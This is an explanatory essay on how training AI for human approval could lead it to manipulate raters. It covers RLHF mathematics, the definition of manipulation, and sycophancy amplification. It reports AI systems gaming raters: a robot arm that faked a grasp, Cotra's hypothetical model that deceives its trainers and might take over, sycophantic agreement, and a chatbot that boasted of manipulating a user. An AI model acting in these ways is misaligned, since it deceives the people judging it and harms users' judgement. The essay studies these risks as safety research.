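# How an AI trained for human approval might manipulate the people who approve it

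## Approval signals and the difference between persuasion and manipulation

Companies train conversational AI systems partly on human approval. People mark the answers they like, and training makes answers of that kind more common. People like correct answers, but they also like confident, flattering and long ones, and training for approval rewards whatever wins it. "Mind-hacking" is an informal name for the worry that such training could teach a system to exploit weaknesses in human judgement. The better a system predicts people, the more effectively it could do so.

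Stating the worry precisely requires terms from both machine learning and philosophy. Machine learning researchers can describe fairly exactly how ratings shape an AI's behaviour. Philosophers have long argued about what separates manipulation from persuasion, and their terms are much less settled.

### How a rating changes a model

An approval signal is any human judgement that developers use to train or select a model, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers. The rater is the person who makes the judgement. The best-known way of training on these signals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the method with a prompt from someone who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking.

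Before RLHF begins, developers have already trained a language model on example conversations to answer questions. This model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt. Sampling it twice produces two different responses. One of Lambert's is blunt and tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warm. It offers sympathy, suggests one quick run-through, and advises picking the one or two points that people should remember and then resting. A rater picks one of the two, and most raters would presumably pick the warm one.

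A single choice carries little information, so developers collect a great many, across many prompts and raters. To these they fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that they have altered to output one number for a prompt and a response. The common assumption, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

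$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the choices raters made. The resulting score predicts human choice, and the formula doesn't include whether the advice is any good.

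In the last step, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward is at best a proxy and, as Lambert warns, training easily over-optimises it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a policy towards high reward and away from its starting behaviour. It is high when the penalty is small and there are many training steps.

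RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, and these rewards don't depend on a rater's impression. The worry about approval applies to the part of training that depends on what people like.

### Three rewards and Goodhart's law

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. "Reward" can refer to three things in this setting, and the paper gives each its own symbol.

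- $R^*$ is true quality, what the developers really want. For the nervous speaker it is how much the reply helps. Finding it out typically takes experts with unlimited time, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is what a rater says. Raters are usually individuals in a hurry. They take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
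- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the number that training maximises, usually the reward model's score.

Suppose sampling produces a third reply to the nervous speaker, telling her that anyone who worries this much is obviously conscientious, that she is a natural, and that she can skip the rehearsal. The reward model, fitted to thousands of choices in which raters preferred the warmer reply, may well give this one the top score. A lot then depends on how real raters judge it.

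If raters find the third reply silly, the gap lies between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$, because the reward model has mispredicted their judgment. This is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier summarising system that was trained on an automatic score and ended up writing barely readable summaries. If raters love the reply, the gap lies between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$, and collecting more ratings of the same sort will not expose it. Wen and colleagues consider this case more harmful but also harder to produce through training, since training optimises only $R^{\text{train}}$ and the trick must also work on real people. However, the reward model was itself trained on human choices, so if people fall for rhetoric, it probably gives rhetoric a high score too.

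Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Approval is therefore a worse guide to quality after an AI has been trained to win it. In a simple model, a response's approval is its quality plus its charm, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Among responses with very high approval, on average half of their lead over the ordinary response comes from charm. If charm has twice the standard deviation of quality, the share is four-fifths. Selecting for approval still raises quality in this model, but more slowly than it raises approval. Quality falls when it conflicts with charm, for example if the most pleasing reply is to tell the speaker not to rehearse.

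### Annotators and users

Some raters are annotators paid by developers, and others are users of the product. Annotators follow written guidelines, so they know what the developer wants, but they often rate answers to other people's questions without knowing whether those answers helped. Users know their own situation and have a stake in it, but they rate only when they choose to, and for their own reasons. They may also come back every day, so earlier replies have already shaped their mood when they judge the next one.

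A trial at Meta gives some idea of how much the preferences of annotators and everyday users can differ. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators' judgements may not reflect users' priorities, and they trained on users' heart reactions in the Meta AI chatbot instead. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. They fitted a reward model to a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three otherwise identical versions of a Llama model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

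In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the heavy weight by 28%. The average helpfulness score dropped by 4% and 16%, respectively. The heavily weighted version also began saying goodbye for no reason. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one conversation the model answered a run of gibberish with repeated goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one as they sign off.

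The farewells look like an error in $R^{\text{train}}$, which rewarded a surface feature that happened to go along with hearts. But the 28% reflects real people pressing the heart more often, so $R^{\text{human}}$ did go up. The effect on $R^*$ is less clear, because the helpfulness score comes from a second reward model, which Han and colleagues fitted to annotators' choices. The trial therefore shows only that users' hearts and annotators' predicted preferences diverged. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where an outsider would also struggle to say what a good answer is.

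### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

The most visible change in Meta's models was a bubblier tone, which is hardly manipulation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophers' work to define where manipulation starts. One of their examples, a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more, can be extended slightly to cover all the terms.

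*Persuasion* is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour that the person could in principle resist. *Rational persuasion* relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, as when a coach explains the evidence on exercise and health and lets the client weigh it. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A coach who shames a client about their body to get them into the gym is manipulating them. *Deception* is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs, as when the coach invents an alarming test result. True statements can also deceive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by bringing up recent crashes that really happened.

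*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and nudging. *Coercion*, which is not a form of persuasion, takes away a person's acceptable alternatives without impairing their reasoning, as when an employer tells the client to get fit or lose their job. *Nudging* changes how the options are laid out, as when the gym puts the stairs in front of the entrance and the lift round the corner.

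*Sycophancy* means affirming a user's views or actions when accuracy or sound judgement calls for disagreement. If the nervous speaker had said she planned to skip the rehearsal, a reply that encouraged her would be sycophantic. If it also left her believing that she was well prepared, it would be deceptive too, at least by a definition based only on how the influence works.

Persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that a gym coach may cite the science and shame the client in the same session. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

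Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. This definition fits the case of a surgeon who exploits a framing effect by quoting a 90% survival rate when a 10% death rate would put the patient off, though whether such a nudge is manipulative is disputed. It fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, because they are hard to miss. In Robert Noggle's early account, manipulators push beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ought to be, for example towards falsehood or excessive guilt. Nagging is also hard to fit into this account, since it needs no trick. In his recent version, manipulation induces a mistake, and giving in against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake. Others have concluded that no definition will cover all the cases.

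The disagreement over how to define manipulation matters for approval signals because a chatbot can win high ratings in different ways. An overconfident tone resembles trickery, while wearing a user down over a long conversation resembles pressure. Two researchers with different definitions could study the same chatbot and report different amounts of manipulation.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

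Many philosophical definitions say that the manipulator acts intentionally. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account this way, and the definition from Susser and colleagues that El-Sayed and colleagues quote also includes "intentionally". This requirement is hard to apply to a trained model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as buying or staying on the page. The algorithm could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. RLHF works in much the same way, with responses in place of page layouts. One could conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate, that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that a careless designer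 is to blame. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. That description fits RLHF well, because the reward formula has no term for how a response won approval.

Carroll and colleagues make the question easier to answer by separating incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would increase its reward in training. They argue that, without constraints, RLHF probably creates an incentive to get raters' approval by any means available, including manipulation, though a model with limited data or too little training may never discover that behaviour. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They note that a definition of manipulation that requires intent is hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure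 intent. They also note that a definition without intent would count a model as manipulative if it produced one manipulative sentence by chance while exploring.

El-Sayed and colleagues count an output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Their test requires neither intent nor secrecy. This seems the better choice for trained systems, because training can instil a manipulative habit with no plan behind it, and the rater is no better off for the lack of a plan. To distinguish such a habit from an accident, one can check how regularly the behaviour occurs and whether training made it more common. Whether the model also predicts how its words will affect the reader is a separate question about its internal workings,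 and it matters because a model that did so might use manipulative tactics that training had never rewarded.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can cause. Process harm is the harm done when influence bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, and outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off. Either can occur without the other. For example, good arguments might persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows the child is allergic to it. A friend might manipulate a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner, which on most views is a good result achieved by regrettable means.

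Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues want to count process harm as well as outcome harm, partly because a model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe before release. Their tests use how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) as a stand-in for process harm, and how far people's beliefs or behaviour change (efficacy) as a stand-in for outcome harm. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) go further, holding that the challenge to a person's autonomy is a deeper harm than any economic loss. Sarah Buss, however, argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because much of it smooths over ordinary social awkwardness.

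With approval signals, the process harm and the outcome harm can fall on different people. A paid annotator who is charmed into approving a wrong answer suffers a small process harm and probably loses nothing else. The outcome harm falls on anyone who later asks a similar question and gets the same sort of answer. When the rater is a user, both harms fall on that user, and the developer's data may show only a thumbs-up.

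## The argument that an approval-seeking AI would exploit human weaknesses

The hypothesis behind "mind-hacking" combines a claim about training with a claim about people. It has four premises:

1. Training makes a response more common if it wins approval.
2. Some responses win approval by exploiting a weakness in the rater's judgement.
3. The system can find such responses, by trial and error or by predicting how people will react.
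4. The approval signal does not correct the result, because raters miss the exploitation or don't mind it.

If all four hold, training will make exploitative responses more common.

Premise 1 describes RLHF. Premise 2 requires less than it seems to. Reinforcement learning usually raises the probability of responses that score above the model's average for a prompt, so an exploitative response can become more likely even if the best honest answer would score higher. Beating that average is easiest on tasks the model does badly.

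Premise 4 can hold even when some raters are alert. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a flattering reply to an honest one, so that the flattering reply scores 1.39 higher under the Bradley–Terry model. If 10% of the raters learn to spot flattery and always reject it, while the rest choose as before, the share preferring the flattering reply falls to 72% and its lead to 0.94. Training still favours the flattery. More than 37.5% of the raters would have to become alert before the honest reply scored higher.

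Different versions of the argument disagree mostly about premise 3, and so about how much the system has to understand.

### A robot hand that seemed to grasp

The simplest version of the argument uses all four premises, but the AI needs only trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on human comparisons, an early form of RLHF. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They took three to five seconds per pair on average.

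OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* reports that a robot trained to grasp objects instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The behaviour probably developed in small steps. Early in training the arm moves more or less at random, and in some clips the gripper happens to cover the object on the screen. A rater with a flat image and only a few seconds to judge it mistakes this for a grasp, or for progress towards one. The reward model learns to score such clips highly, and the policy produces more of them. The policy needs no information about people beyond the score. In this case raters had difficulty judging depth from one camera angle, but training would also have reinforced behaviour that exploited any other weakness, provided it raised the score.

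The researchers found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped policies from exploiting errors in the reward model. The false grasp, however, came from a gap between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$. More comparisons of the same kind could not have exposed it, because the raters would have seen the same misleading picture. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the display, which helped raters judge depth. The post gives no figures for the grasping robot, so it shows that such exploitation can happen but provides little evidence of how often.

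### Human values as a target

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested that human values might have weaknesses similar to two familiar failures of machine learning. An *adversarial example* is an input that makes a model go badly wrong, often an ordinary image with changes too small for a person to see. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it is later used in. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations, so Dai saw no reason to expect them to produce sensible answers everywhere else.

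Dai therefore worried that an AI that sincerely tries to find out what people most want could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. It might give them something like a much stronger video-game addiction, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He also expected some people to use AI to change other people's values deliberately. He thought attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily measure whether they have changed the target's mind, while defenders have to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

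Dai's version rests on human weaknesses, some process that searches for whatever people respond to most strongly, and the lack of a reliable check on the result. Approval training is one of several such processes, so this version doesn't depend on premise 1, the claim about approval training.

The researchers who replied mostly accepted that people have such weaknesses but disagreed about how much they matter. One pointed out that people can reason explicitly and notice when something is beyond their understanding. Explicit reasoning has also worked far outside the environment in which humans evolved, while image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or one can override the other. He cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human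 manipulators had already got past both.

In a related discussion, another commenter trusted gut feeling more than reflection, because a grand theory of society may recommend mass killing even though it feels wrong. Dai replied with the example of a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures evolve by accident. Gut feelings formed in ordinary life don't help much in deciding whether it is all right to switch the game off after saving it, or whether it matters if one never plans to resume it.

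Even highly capable machine learning systems can have exploitable weaknesses, which makes it plausible that humans have them too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, describes a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The essay also notes that people may be harder to attack, because experiments on humans are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain as they can a neural network. A model of human behaviour could lower the cost of experiments, because an attacker can query it millions of times. Experimenters have since trained adversaries on models of human choice.

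### A model that understands its raters

Ajeya Cotra gives a more demanding version of the argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that uses human feedback on a wide range of tasks to train a model called Alex, until Alex can do scientific research on its own. By then, she argues, Alex would understand that it is a model in training and would know a lot about the psychology of the people who rate it. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect grades.

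Such a model could play what Cotra calls the training game, making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge and knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever that scored better. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by fudging the truth about heliocentrism than by reporting it. The model could also be extra charming, as baristas are for tips, or recommend quick fixes whose problems only appear later.

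In her view, the obvious remedies change which tricks work. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters, Alex has an incentive to learn their biases. If Magma sets up situations that tempt Alex to lie and penalises it for lying, Alex has an incentive to learn to recognise those situations. Honesty could score as well as playing the training game only if training contained no situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would score higher.

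This version also uses all four premises, but the system finds exploitative responses by predicting people. Cotra uses "incentivized" in much the same sense as Carroll and colleagues, so the argument still has to show that training would find this behaviour, and this is its weakest point. A model might get most of the same reward through separate habits, such as echoing users' politics and sounding confident about medicine, without any general policy of disregarding what people intend. Cotra considers the related idea that training might favour honesty because honesty is simpler. She answers that it would be risky to count on training being powerful enough to produce Alex but too weak to find the behaviour that scores best. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that Alex would end up with a single strategy.

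Cotra's further conclusion that AI would probably take over also assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training scales far enough, and that the companies take only basic precautions. She makes the assumptions about racing and precautions to simplify the analysis, without claiming that they are true. Her argument about raters could hold even if her conclusion about takeover is wrong. She compares white lies told to raters in a laboratory to what advertisers and consultants do all the time, and worries more about what the underlying strategy would lead to once the model had real power.

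### Telling selection from strategy

Training selected the robot's behavior because it worked, and no planning was involved. The model in Cotra's scenario acts strategically, predicting how a rater will react and choosing its response accordingly.

Selection can only spread tricks that appear during training. If one response in 10,000 contains a certain trick, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.2, almost half of all responses will contain it after 50 rounds. But if the trick turns up once in a billion responses and training samples only a million, it will almost certainly never appear, so training can't reinforce it. A model that predicts how people will react might still produce it at the first attempt.

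*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that the chance of an exploit depends on similar factors: whether the grader's output directly trains the system, how much computing power the system has, and how much it knows about the grader. The essay adds that the "adversary" may in practice be a fairly stupid process, such as the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training.

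Some tests could help to separate the two:

| Test | Expected from selection alone | Expected from strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce raters with a weakness that training never rewarded the model for exploiting | The old tricks continue, whether or not they fit | The model switches to a trick that fits, without more training |
| Make it clear that no person will judge the answer | The tricks mostly persist | The tricks fade, especially where they cost accuracy |
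| Track the behaviour through training | It grows from rare instances that earned reward | It can appear before training has rewarded it |
| Examine the model's internal workings | Features of the prompt trigger the trick directly | The model represents what the rater will believe, and altering that representation changes the response |

None of these is decisive. Selection can produce habits that depend on the audience, so a model that flatters only some people may have learned a rule about who responds well. Experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings have looked for such targeting. A third possibility is imitation. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including sales pitches and love letters, before any rater sees their output, so a manipulative reply that has never earned a reward may be copied from a human manipulator. Running the same tests on the model before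 approval training would help to rule this out.

Good behaviour is ambiguous too. Cotra notes that if a model stops misbehaving after researchers penalise it, they may have removed the problem, or the model may have learned to recognise their tests. She expects optimists and pessimists to cite the same results as support for their views for years.

### Why a trained model need not want approval

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the problem of exploited graders is specific to designs in which one part of the AI proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the AI's only aim is a high score. Any grader overrates some plans by mistake. The more plans the AI considers, the more likely it is that the winning plan scored highest because the grader overrated it, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

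Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares only about what she would judge to be hard work. At first the two behave alike. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, thinks better of plans that involve spending time near the gym. The child who cares about her judgement will start to favour such plans and, with growing intelligence, will find ever stranger ways to impress her, which the child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for.

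Training a model on a grader's scores doesn't necessarily make it seek the grader's approval. In Turner's view, reward shapes a model by strengthening whatever computation led to the reward. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may learn to seek out litter without ever caring about the reward.

How far this holds is disputed. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's claims as true and important but restates them more narrowly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a disagreement with the writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the disagreement. Algorithms that only reinforce past actions are commonly distinguished from those that plan ahead with a model of the world, to which Turner's claim applies less clearly.

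The objection weakens the strategic version of the argument because it means we can't simply infer a model's goals from how people trained it. Cotra argues that even if Alex had goals other than reward, it would still benefit from scoring highly while people controlled its training, since training would otherwise push it away from those goals or from acting on them. But this reply makes the strong assumption that the model already has long-term goals and plans around them.

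The version based on selection holds up much better. If reward strengthens whatever came before it, then raters who reward flattery strengthen flattery, whether or not the model cares about ratings. In Turner's parable, suppose praise shaped children as mechanically as reward shapes a network, and the mother praised her child slightly more on days spent near the gym. The child would develop a habit of going there without ever thinking about the mother's opinion. The grasping robot is a real example of this process, and its behavior can be explained without supposing that it wanted a good rating.

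Turner's objection limits how far the exploitation goes. A model that flatters out of habit, without aiming for high ratings, will not search for better tricks. However, developers can add that search themselves, for example by generating a hundred replies and showing the user the one a reward model scores highest. The whole system then optimises for the reward model's score, whether or not the language model inside it does. Developers also choose between versions of a model partly on ratings, so they can select for exploitation without intending to.

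### Hacked beliefs and hacked values

The robot's raters mistakenly believed that the gripper held the object. A second camera would have shown them their mistake, but no comparable check exists for judgments about values.

One commenter asked Dai how a person's values could be wrong if those values are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer. His intuition was that values make sense in a limited range of situations, and that outside it they produce more or less random answers that don't deserve to count as what the person really wants. He also thought that some values are more arbitrary than others, so that a value someone acquired because a cosmic ray hit their brain has a weaker claim to count than one they learned as a child or can justify philosophically.

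Many apparent changes in values may be changes in belief. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix up people's ends with their beliefs about how to achieve them. A rater who wants a nervous speaker to do well in tomorrow's presentation may reward reassuring replies in the belief that reassurance helps. A model that learns to reassure her regardless of the consequences has exploited that belief. Correcting the belief can show whether the rater's values changed. If the rater learns that reassured speakers rehearse less and do worse, and then stops preferring reassurance, the underlying value was intact. Dai similarly suggested that ineffective charities may exploit the part of the mind that estimates how much good we are doing.

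A hacked value would be a preference that survives when the person learns the relevant facts, and that came from an influence they would reject if they understood it. A gambler who knows the odds and wishes they could stop is a fairly clear case, because their own wish is the standard for judging the preference. Someone who has come to love the casino is harder to judge. Their later self welcomes an influence that their earlier self would have rejected, and it is not obvious which self should decide. An approval signal always comes from the later self, after the influence has taken effect.

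### An engineer's account of attachment

In January 2023 a software engineer who writes under the name "blaked" published an account of how a chatbot had "hacked" his mind. He had worked in technology for more than a decade, had studied AI safety, and thought of language models as glorified autocomplete. He set up a character called Charlotte on the service Character.AI, supposedly a highly advanced AI designed to be an ideal girlfriend. He expected shallow flirtation, but the wit of the replies won him over, especially when the chatbot answered his sarcasm with more sarcasm.

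Over several days he came to see Charlotte as a person who happened to run on different hardware. When the chatbot produced lines asking whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment, he felt he was in the wrong. He began planning to train another model on their conversations so she could return with a better memory. The effect on him weakened after he restarted the chat and the character boasted of manipulating people to bring about AI supremacy.

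This testimony bears on premise 2, that people have weaknesses a system can exploit. Knowing how language models work didn't protect him. He never forgot that he was talking to one, but what he cared about changed, and he later couldn't believe he had accepted some of his ideas from that week. The change resembles a hacked value, although one could also say he was temporarily mistaken about what Charlotte was.

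In replies to readers, he said that when an answer disappointed him, he generated alternatives, continued from the one that made the most sense, and rated the answers. This matters for premise 3 because selecting answers by his own reactions could have produced a companion well fitted to his weaknesses even if the model could not predict him.

The account cannot show that approval training caused the attachment, since it offers no comparison with a model that lacked such training. The prompt specified a romantic companion, which may have been enough to produce it. The account also cannot show that the system planned anything, and blaked himself attributed its boasts about manipulation to science-fiction clichés. He was depressed at the time and had just come out of a relationship, and one sceptical reader thought he had changed the subject whenever the character became unconvincing. This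 reader asked the same character how to bring a dead cow back to life and was told to contact a local necromancer. Other readers reported experiences like blaked's, but people who had chatted for a week and felt nothing had little reason to write in.

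## How training amplifies the biases of human raters

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculated, for an idealised case, how much training on a reward learned from human ratings changes a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes. They also identified which property of the ratings determines whether that tendency rises or falls. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief. For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that they think it does. Each response either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

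### How training reweights responses

Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to some fixed prompt before RLHF, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that response. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero if the two policies match and grows as they move apart. $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure, since a large $\beta$ reduces the penalty for drifting.

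The policy that maximises this is

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[e^{\beta r(y)}\right]$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. Only the second part depends on $\pi$, and it is best when $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

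Training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one response scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta=2$.

The effect on any behaviour follows in a few lines. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the rate before training gives

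$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the responses the model already gives, it tends to go along with a high $e^{\beta r}$.

This simplifies if we split the responses into two groups. Let $p$ be the share that agree before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting responses. Training then changes the rate of agreement by $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z$. Equivalently, it multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the rate barely changes if the model already agrees almost always or almost never.

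When the pressure is weak ($\beta$ is small), $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' average rewards. When $\beta$ is large, the highest rewards dominate $m_1$ and $m_0$.

### Two illustrations

Both use invented numbers. In the first, 30% of the base model's responses agree with the false belief, and agreement earns 1 while correction earns 0. In the second, one response in 1,000 earns 5 and the rest earn 0.

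| Optimisation pressure | Share agreeing (1 point ahead) | Share of the rare response (5 points ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 41% | 1.2% |
| β = 1 | 54% | 13% |
| β = 2 | 76% | 96% |

In the first illustration at $\beta=1$, the odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training multiplies them by 2.72, giving 1.16, a share of 54%. In the second, the odds start at about 0.001 and training multiplies them by $e^5$, or 148.

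The rare response hardly matters at low pressure but dominates as pressure increases. The small-$\beta$ formula predicts that its probability rises by half a percentage point at $\beta=1$, but the true rise is nearly 13 points. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Making a one-in-1,000 response certain gives a KL divergence of $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, which the objective divides by $\beta$. At $\beta=2$ the penalty is about 3.5 points of reward, less than the 5 points gained. The penalty for a one-in-a-million response would be only twice as large.

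A manipulative reply that the base model almost never gives can therefore become the trained model's usual reply if raters score it highly enough, and so can a rare honest reply. Suppose agreement always earns a reward of 1, while corrections earn 0 except for 1% of them, which earn 5. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, training raises that share to 32% at $\beta=1$ but lowers it to 1.4% at $\beta=2$. Shapira and colleagues use an example of this form to show that the effect can reverse direction as optimization pressure rises.

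Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed (very large errors are rare, but more common than under an exponential distribution), some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, even with the KL penalty. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

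A similar result holds for best-of-$N$ selection, where developers draw $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest reward. The other $N-1$ draws all score lower than a response $y$ with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, where $U(y)$ is the share of base responses that score no higher than $y$. The change in the rate of agreement is then $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\,U^{N-1})$, which depends on how responses rank by reward but not on how far apart their rewards are. In the first illustration, best-of-4 agrees unless all four draws are corrections, so agreement rises to 76%. In the second, best-of-100 finds the rare response less than 10% of the time, however high its reward.

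### How a rater's bias enters the reward

All this assumes that the reward favours agreement in the first place. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater picks one response over another equal the difference between their rewards. Take every pair that contains one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correcting response $y_0$, and average both sides:

$$\text{average of }\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ preferred})}{P(y_0\text{ preferred})}=\text{average reward for agreeing}-\text{average reward for correcting}$$

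The left side measures the raters' bias, and the right side is the reward gap. So under weak pressure, the sign of the raters' bias determines whether training makes the model more sycophantic.

Training can amplify even a slight bias. If raters pick the agreeing response 56% of the time in every such pair, its reward is only 0.24 higher. A model that agrees 30% of the time before training then agrees 35% of the time at $\beta=1$, 59% at $\beta=5$ and 83% at $\beta=10$.

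The side that wins more comparisons can still have the lower average reward, because the reward gap is an average of log-odds, not of win rates. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections. Real choices also don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias still produces a positive reward gap, but a small one may not.

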